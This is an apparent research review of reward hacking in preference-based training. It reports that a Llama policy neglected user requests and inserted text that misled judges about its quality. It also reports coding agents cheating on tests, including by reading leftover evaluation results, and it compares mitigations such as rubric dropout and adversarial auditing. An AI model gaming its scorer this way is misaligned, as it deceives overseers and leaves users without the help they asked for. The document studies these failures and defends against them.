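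*Non-reasoning* judges learned to output the score directly. *Reasoning* judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Each Qwen3 judge then served as a fixed scorer for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. The policies trained with GRPO instead of preference pairs, for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not trained on. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to another 1,000 prompts.

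Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum score from their training judge. With non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at the gold scores would have considered the training successful.

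The answers were bad because the Llama policy had learned to neglect the user's request and add text that misled the judge about their quality. Liu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers, and adding rules against this particular strategy did not help.

A training judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

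| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | very high |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | very high |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | fell |

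The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning led to policies that the gold judge scored highly.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective, although they are clear about how the policies earned their scores. A less favourable explanation is that a judge that learns the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its errors, so a policy that exploits one judge also exploits the other. The non-reasoning judges imitated the gold judge less closely and had different weaknesses, so the gold judge's scores exposed the policies that exploited them. If so, the gold judge became a less informative endpoint as the scorer became more like it.

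The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, even though its judge, GPT-4.1, had supplied no training labels. GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs, and the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Arena-Hard's prompts and judging format differed from those of the main experiment. However, GPT-4.1 was not fully independent of gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI developed both and they may share training data or methods.

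Exploits don't always transfer so well. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to write overlong answers, repeat earlier turns and ask needless questions. These tricks all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in training. Simple exploits of a weak judge may transfer less than exploits found against a close copy of a strong judge, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

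### What can each kind of endpoint detect?

| Endpoint | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Exploits specific to the scorer | Weaknesses that language models share, and faults in a common rubric |
| Blind human comparison | Answers that ignore the request or only sound good to a model | Errors that raters can't check, and features that people overrate too |
| Executable tests or known answers | Wrong results, however well presented | Faults outside the tests, and most qualities of open-ended writing |
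| Counts of length and format | Drift in a feature that someone thought to count | Every other feature, and whether the drift does any harm |

A second language-model judge is the cheapest general endpoint, but its errors correlate with the scorer's. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored errors that the judges shared. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* likewise advises calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

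In an iterative loop, this calibration has to happen every round, because each update produces a new policy whose answers may cause new kinds of judging errors. Suppose a judge and a group of human raters both give the initial policy a 50% win rate against some baseline. After three rounds, the judge gives the new policy 65% and the raters give it 54%. The judge's bias relative to the raters has grown by 11 points. The raters need to label only a random sample of the answers that the judge scores.

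Human comparison is noisy as well as slow. In their study of judge families, Awuni and colleagues had three language researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. This kind of noise makes real differences look smaller. If raters guess on half the pairs, a policy with a true win rate of 60% will score about 55%.

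Human readers are much better at noticing gross failures than at measuring small gains. In the reasoning-judge experiment, reading a few answers would have revealed the problem, because nearly every answer had it. Rarer faults require reading more answers, but still a manageable number. If a fault affects one answer in twenty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example about 95% of the time.

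Tests that run code don't depend on anyone's taste, but they have gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, tested programs on cases the agents had not seen. On unambiguous problems, no program that cheated outright passed all of these hidden tests. However, the test suites did not cover every behaviour, so a failure could reflect a gap in the suite instead of cheating. Some agents also cheated and still failed even the visible tests, so a check limited to successful programs would miss them.

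The agent also must not have access to the answers. Some of Wahi's early benchmark runs had no sandbox, so agents could read the results of earlier evaluations left in the workspace, and they used those results as an answer key.

A drop in GSM8K score is good evidence that the policy has become worse at school mathematics, but we can't tell from an unchanged score whether it has become better at writing letters or giving advice.

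Counts of length, lists or bold text are easy to compute and can show drift as soon as it begins. They stop being held-out endpoints once the training reward includes them. When the dialogue researchers added a length-based reward, their policies learned to exploit the judge in other ways.

### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Suppose a developer saves many checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the baseline, so each has a true win rate of 50%. The developer tests each one on *n* prompts and reports the highest win rate. Each measured win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the highest will on average be above 50% through luck alone.

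| Equal checkpoints tested | Expected best, 100 prompts (%) | Expected best, 400 prompts (%) | Expected best, 1,600 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 53.1 |

On a fresh set of prompts, the winning checkpoint would fall back to 50% on average. The table assumes that sampling errors are independent across checkpoints, which makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Checkpoints from the same run write similar answers to the same prompts, and if their results have a correlation of 0.75, the excess over 50% is half as large as the table shows.

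The same thing happens with human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of one model, submitted to Chatbot Arena, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer who submitted two copies and published only the higher score would gain about six points on average without improving the model.

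Using each result to decide what to try next can do more harm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, illustrate this with random data in which the attributes are unrelated to the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes. An imaginary analyst keeps only attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds one standard deviation in both. About 500 should pass by chance. The analyst then predicts the label by combining the votes of 500 of them.

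No classifier can truly beat 50% on such data, yet this one scores over 63% on the held-out set. The surviving attributes have an average held-out correlation of only about 0.015. One correlation that small is negligible, but 500 in the right direction are enough to produce that score. The analyst used the held-out examples only to confirm findings, never to fit the classifier. A developer does something similar by trying many small changes to the rubric, β or the prompt mix and keeping each one that slightly raises the endpoint.

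Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls what the analyst learns from each use of the held-out set. For any measure the analyst chooses, it compares the training average with the held-out average. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the held-out set's size.

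Thresholdout's formal guarantee would require about 4.5 million held-out examples to keep 20 measures accurate to within 5 points with 95% overall confidence, even if none of them overfitted. The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% result. A more basic limitation for preference training is that Thresholdout protects against the luck term ε but not against a biased judge.

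Reusing a held-out set often does little harm in ordinary practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where teams had tested their models repeatedly on the public set but only once on the final set. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, ran a more controlled test with 36,000 models. In each run, they trained 30 models with random settings, then compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. For 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and architecture, choosing on the test set inflated accuracy, on average, by less than the normal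 variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but tuning only one of the models being compared this way gave it an advantage.

These findings transfer only partly to preference loops. The benchmarks in the controlled test had known labels, so there were no judge biases to exploit, and the researchers chose the 30 settings at random instead of adapting each to the last result. Repeatedly selecting checkpoints with a language-model judge favours those that score well by chance and those that the judge overrates, and adding prompts reduces only the first effect.

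A dashboard with many measures may also be riskier than a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study a benchmark with several criteria that users can weight as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed to track the best score over *k* submissions grows with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the required size grows with √*k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions then requires a test set ten times as large, instead of twice as large.

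Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining the rules according to the feedback. With feedback on several criteria, the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when only a new best overall score was visible. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a normal training project would make, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

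Small sets can give misleading results after much less tuning. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until it matched human labels on 80% of them. On the full suite of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If its results on the original 15 did not change, it matched about 41% of the other 39.

### Are human raters independent?

Blind human comparison is mostly independent of a language-model scorer, but not entirely. Many reward models are trained on human preferences, so they also learn human biases. If people overrate confident answers, a scorer trained on their choices probably will too, and new raters will confirm the resulting gain. Their ratings are still good evidence that people like the answers.

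People's tastes may also change as they read more of the policy's writing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this as a loop between a generator and its users. Each output *y* has a list of features φ(*y*), and users' preferences are a set of weights *w* on those features. As in the model of Ferbach and colleagues, the next generator learns from the outputs that users select. The weights then move toward the average features of what the generator now produces:

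$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w_t+\alpha\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}),$$

where α is the speed of the change and $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average over the new generator's outputs.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers have lists, and people initially have no preference between lists and prose. With an invented α of 0.5 and strong selection in each round, exposure to lists creates a small preference for them. Selection then increases the share of lists, which strengthens the preference. Lists reach 72% of answers after four rounds and 85% after six. By then, people would choose a list over equally good prose 64% of the time. In a blind comparison, the new policy would beat the original about 53.5% of the time, even though it would be no better by the raters' original standards.

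Wei and colleagues prove that when the generator trains only on selected outputs, any single output with a large enough initial advantage can displace all the others, and users' preferences then settle on its features. Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to one stable outcome regardless of the starting point. The bounds in their proof suggest that this guarantee holds only if selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, though larger shares may be stable in practice.

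The theory takes α as given, so how fast real preferences drift is an empirical question. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions and AI assistance made their writing more alike. Drift could matter for a product that learns from the same users for years, but it is unlikely to matter in a training run that lasts a few days and uses raters who have never seen the policy. A simple way to check for drift is to mix some old answer pairs into every rating session and see whether the raters' verdicts on them change.

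### A protocol for an iterative run

Hardt thinks that fixing every analysis in advance is too restrictive for most data analysis. But a loop with a few planned rounds is simple enough that researchers can fix at least the analyses of the main outcomes in advance.

1. *Fix the endpoints before training.* Write down the prompts, judges, rubrics, sample sizes and stopping rule. Include a judge from a family that supplied neither the scorer nor its labels, and give it a separately written rubric. Add blind human comparisons, some tasks with known answers, and counts of length and formatting.
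2. *Measure round zero.* Run every endpoint on the initial policy. Also have the judges and raters compare two independent sets of its answers. Neither set is better, so the result should be close to 50%, and repeating the comparison shows how much the endpoint varies by chance.
3. *Measure every round in the same way.* Save the answers, so that one unchanged judge can grade all rounds together. Read at least 60 random answers per round, without looking at their scores first.
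4. *Train a comparison policy on fixed pairs.* Start from the same weights and use the same scorer, prompts and number of training steps, but sample all its pairs from the initial policy. If the main run resets its reference policy between rounds, reset this one at the same points. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of regeneration from that of the reset.
5. *Keep one endpoint for a single final use.* Give it new prompts and, if possible, new raters. Use it only after choosing the final checkpoints, on the initial policy and on both trained ones, and report the result whatever it is.

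In each row of this table, the main run's training score has risen.

| Other results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Human ratings, the outside judge and known answers all improve | The policy is better at the kinds of task measured |
| The outside judge's scores rise, but human ratings and known answers do not | The language models share a bias |
| People prefer the new answers, but accuracy on known answers falls | The answers have become more appealing and less reliable, at least on those tasks |
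| Only length or formatting rises | The policy has adapted to the scorer's bias |
| Regenerated pairs give a higher training score than fixed pairs, but both policies do equally well on the endpoints | Regeneration has mostly amplified bias |
| Both policies decline equally on the endpoints | The cause is probably the scorer or the training settings, not regeneration |
| The regular endpoints improve, but the reserved one does not | Repeated selection has inflated the regular endpoints, or the gain does not extend to new prompts |

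A flat result is evidence against an improvement only if the test was large enough to detect one. If people truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time, a test with 100 comparisons has only about a 17% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 800 comparisons. It therefore makes sense to reserve most of the human ratings for the final test and use smaller samples during training to look for obvious failures.

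## Which training choices limit the problem?

If endpoints like these show that a policy has drifted toward its scorer's bias, the developer can change the training. Some choices slow the spread of a bias without removing it, such as keeping the original reference policy, restarting each round from the initial model with pooled data, or softening the labels as CREAM does. Others target the bias itself by correcting the scorer, the labels or the reward during training. Correcting the scorer usually requires someone to identify the bias first, while correcting the labels or the reward might also reduce a bias that nobody has noticed.

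### Separating format from quality in the scorer

Zhang and colleagues, who showed how few biased pairs it takes to distort a reward model, also tried to build one that ignores formatting. They first deleted every training pair with bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They then gave the model two output heads, $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for format. This adapts ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length.

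The first of two losses is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r^A(x,y_w)+r^D(x,y_w)-r^A(x,y_l)-r^D(x,y_l)\big).$$

Together, the heads must therefore explain all the labels, including the biased ones. The second loss determines which head explains what. If *c* is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch, it is

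$$\mathcal{L}_C=\big|\rho(r^A,c)\big|-\rho(r^D,c).$$

This is lowest when the quality head has no correlation with formatting and the format head has a perfect one. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda\mathcal{L}_C$, and the developer can then discard the format head and score answers with $r^A$ alone. (The paper says that its evaluation uses $r^D$, which contradicts its own definitions and is probably a slip.)

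Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers, so many batches contain none and the correlation becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the second loss for batches without it.

| Reward model | Preference for bold (%) | Preference for lists (%) | Average RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
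| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Two heads for bold, unsorted, λ = 0.1 | 56.0 | – | 76.1 |
| Two heads for bold, sorted, λ = 0.1 | 54.5 | – | 85.6 |
| Two heads for bold and lists, sorted, λ = 0.2 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |

The accuracy figures leave out test pairs in which only one answer has the formatting. Without sorting, doubling λ to 0.2 lowers the preference for bold to 53.5% but also lowers accuracy to 72.7%. Sorting prevents nearly all of this loss of accuracy.

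The method corrects only for features that someone thought to count. It can also remove useful information, because a list sometimes makes an answer better, and the loss penalises any correlation between lists and the quality score. Correcting one bias can also worsen another. Other researchers made the reward model OffsetBias by correcting several biases in an existing one. It preferred bold text in 77.5% of test pairs, down from 95.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0% because its training data did not target formatting.

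Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank existing language models, but did not train a policy on it. The closest evidence from policy training is in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used ODIN as a baseline. Training Llama-3.1-8B with PPO and an ordinary reward model increased its average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens. With ODIN, the average grew to only 192 tokens, and the overlap with reference summaries was about the same.

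### Teaching the scorer with counterfactual pairs

Vagueness and flattery are harder to count than bold words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured biases toward such features using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less, so both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Averaged over five features, four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

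To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from their training data in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label the same. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
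|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. There was little to correct for structure and sycophancy, because people favored structured answers about as often as the reward models did and sycophantic ones slightly more often. A developer should therefore check what people prefer before treating a scorer's preference for some feature as a bias.

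The training pairs also make overcorrection likely. In the rewritten pairs, jargon appears only in the rejected answer, so it predicts the label perfectly. The aim is for the scorer to ignore jargon, but these pairs teach it to penalize jargon. Pairs that differ only in jargon and are labelled as ties would be closer to that aim.

The human votes are a good outside measure because they were not used in the fine-tuning. But GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's imitation of jargon better than jargon in general. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves. The researchers did not train a policy, so it is unknown how much a policy's answers would change.

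### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A developer who can't name the bias can still compare the scorer's labels with people's. *Debiased DPO*, from Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, uses a large set of *N* pairs with machine labels $\hat z$ and a smaller set of *n* pairs with human labels *z*. The machine labels the second set too. If $\ell_i(z)$ is the DPO loss on pair *i* under label *z*, the corrected loss is

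$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{machine}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{human}}w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the machine labels. The second estimates how far the machine's errors distort that loss, by comparing the two labels on the same pairs, and subtracts the estimate. The weight $w_i$ is needed because the two sets may contain answers from different models:

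$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{machine}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{machine}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2|x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{machine}}$ and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ are the models that wrote the answers for the machine-labelled and human-labelled sets. A human-labelled pair counts for more if its answers are typical of the machine-labelled set.

The bracket is zero if the two labels agree; otherwise it equals minus the DPO margin in favour of the machine's choice. Subtracting it adds that margin, times $w_i/n$, to the loss, so training pushes the policy away from the machine's choice. Ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero, but this extra term has no lower limit, so a policy could keep reducing it by memorising the disputed human pairs. Short training probably limits this.

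The correction rests on several assumptions about the human sample:

- The human labels define what counts as correct, so any bias that people have remains.
- The prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, and the human-labelled comparisons are independent of one another.
- Any answer likely to appear in the machine-labelled set also has a reasonable chance of appearing in the human one. Otherwise no weighting can make up for its absence.
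- The weights are known or well estimated.

Under these and some technical conditions, Xia and colleagues prove that the part of the error due to the human sample shrinks like $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where ν is how often the machine and human labels disagree. By this bound, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs requires a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%.

The main tests used existing datasets in which 40% of the labels were flipped at random, and the correct labels were then restored on 20% of the pairs. A third test used a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with the much larger Qwen3-30B standing in for people. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B in every test. The figures are win rates against reference answers.

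| Test | Starting policy (%) | DPO on mixed labels (%) | Debiased DPO (%) | DPO on correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The gains are large, but random flips weaken the training signal without favouring lists or flattery, so the first two tests provide little evidence about a shared bias. The weak-judge test is more relevant, but Qwen3-30B supplied both the "human" labels and the final verdicts, so a shift toward that model's biases would count as an improvement. Xia and colleagues also did not report DPO on the correctly labelled 20% alone, so we can't tell how much the machine labels contributed.

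A small bias could also be hard to detect in the human sample. If it changes 2% of the labels, 1,000 human-labelled pairs contain about 20 examples of it. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two careful raters disagreed on a third of pairs, which would be over 300 of these 1,000. That noise averages out in a large enough sample, but in a sample this size it could easily hide the 20 pairs.

### Changing which criteria earn a reward

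When a judge scores answers against a rubric that never changes, a cheap trick that satisfies one criterion pays off at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric each time. If criterion *k* has weight $a_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k d_k\,a_k\,s_k}{\sum_k d_k\,a_k},$$

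where $d_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. At least three criteria always remain. Every answer to a prompt faces the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable, and the selection changes at each training step.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. The training judge, or *proxy*, was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the proxy and a *gold* judge from another family, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on benchmarks outside the training data. The *overclaim* measure is the share of criteria that the proxy marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects. These are the results for the largest model:

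| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak gold score (%) | Medical: late gold score (%) | Medical: overclaim (%) | Science: peak gold score (%) | Science: late gold score (%) | Science: overclaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The late scores and the overclaim figures are averages over steps 400 to 600. Dropout had little effect on the peak gold score but reduced the decline after it, and it barely lowered scores on the training rubrics. On the science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

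The gold judge is a fairly independent measure, since it supplied no training labels, and physicians wrote the rubrics for the medical benchmark. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its scores fall while the proxy's rise, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could. Both judges use the same benchmark rubrics, so neither would reveal a fault in the rubrics themselves. In science, every answer that the policy trained without dropout produced late in training reached the length limit, so part of its decline may come from answers being cut off.

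Dropout can fail in at least two ways. If too few criteria remain, they no longer cover what makes an answer good, and at 60% dropout the late medical score was half a point lower than without dropout. It can also fail to remove overlapping criteria at the same time. If three criteria reward the same trick, dropping each half the time removes all three in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which improved the gold score further in both subjects at every model size. However, most comparisons rest on one run per setting, and dropping criteria individually at 50% made no difference for the smallest model on medical questions.

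It isn't clear why the method works. On average, dropout only rescales the difference between an answer's reward and its group's mean, so a successful trick is still rewarded. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest when a single heavily weighted criterion decides the comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvements, but they present this only as an intuition.

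### Adding penalties for new exploits

A reward model has no list of criteria to drop, but a developer can subtract penalties from its score. In Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model writes these penalties while training continues. An answer then earns

$$s-\lambda m,$$

where *s* is the reward model's score and *m* is the number of current penalties that a judge finds the answer has triggered. The penalty weight λ was 0.5.

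Every five steps, a large model read 32 recent answers, each marked as scoring above or below its group's average. It looked for undesirable patterns in the above-average answers and could add one penalty if it had evidence from at least two prompts. A penalty was dropped once no sampled answer triggered it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps, using a variant of GRPO. The tasks were counselling and writing short stories. The outside measures were MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, and EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark.

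| Training reward | MindEval: peak | MindEval: steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench: peak | EQ-Bench: steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalised policies earned lower scores from the reward model but did better on both benchmarks. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty targeted it. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent reward hacking, but adding penalties afterwards still helped. The counselling prompts and reward model are private, so that half of the experiment is hard to repeat.

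This method doesn't require anyone to know the bias in advance, but a language model must recognise it as a fault. The pattern must also be fairly common. If 5% of answers have it, independently of the prompt, about 47% of the samples will contain examples from at least two prompts, but only about 4% will if the rate is 1%.

Beigi and colleagues instead use a detector trained against exploits in advance. One policy, the *Hacker*, learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model, while an *Auditor* learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The trained Auditor estimates how likely each answer is to be genuine, and PPO training multiplies the reward by a power of that probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PPO raised the rate of cheating on programming tests from 3.8% to 56.9%, while PPO with the Auditor raised it to 18.4%. The policy trained with the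 Auditor also solved slightly more problems under held-out tests, 38.4% against 37.1%.

The Auditor stays frozen during the final training, so the policy may still find exploits that the Hacker missed. The effect of the multiplication also depends on where the reward model's zero lies. Moving a suspicious answer's score toward zero discourages the answer if the score is positive, but raises the score if it is negative.

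### What carries over to regenerated pairs?

None of these experiments trained DPO on regenerated pairs. Experiments on other remedies did, including those on length penalties (DICE and SCIR) and retrained scorers (D2PO and Mutual-Taught).

| Remedy | Biases it could correct | Policy training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-head reward model | Known ones that can be counted | None for formatting, PPO for length |
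| Counterfactual pairs | Known ones that can be described | None |
| Debiased DPO | Unknown ones that people don't share | DPO on fixed pairs |
| Rubric dropout | Unknown ones that depend on a few criteria | GRPO |
| Evolving penalties | Unknown ones that a language model can notice | A variant of GRPO |
| Adversarial auditing | Unknown ones similar to the Hacker's exploits | PPO |

A corrected scorer is the easiest change to carry over to a loop where the model generates its own preference pairs, because the loop needs only a ranking. But hard labels can magnify any remaining bias. The two-head model still preferred lists in 53.0% of test pairs, and in the earlier DPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a nearly neutral reward model may have been enough to make lists more common.

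Rubric dropout might suit preference pairs. If one criterion decides a pair, dropping it could reverse the label, while an answer that is better on most criteria would usually still win. Across many prompts, this would restore some of the opposing pairs that hard labels remove. However, in iterative DPO each pair typically keeps its label for the whole round, so the selection of criteria would change far less often than in GRPO.

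Evolving penalties would have a similar delay. Baldo and colleagues could update theirs up to 40 times in one run, but a three-round DPO run ranks new answers only three times, so a trick could spread through a whole round before any penalty applied to it.

The difficulty with Debiased DPO is that its human-labelled answers become less typical of what the policy writes as the policy changes, which makes the weights more uneven. If the logarithm of $w_i$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, then 1,000 human labels are equivalent to only about 18 equally weighted ones. A spread of that size is plausible, since training changed the log-probabilities of single answers by 4 and 6 in the ice example. Xia and colleagues also tested a related method that samples new answers throughout training but keeps the same human-labelled set. With model-generated labels on the summarisation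 task, this method beat its uncorrected version by only 1.4 to 2.3 points.

Having people label a random sample of each round's new pairs would avoid this problem. All the weights would equal 1, and the sample would include whatever the policy had recently started to do. But those labels would be part of training, so they could not also serve as a held-out endpoint.
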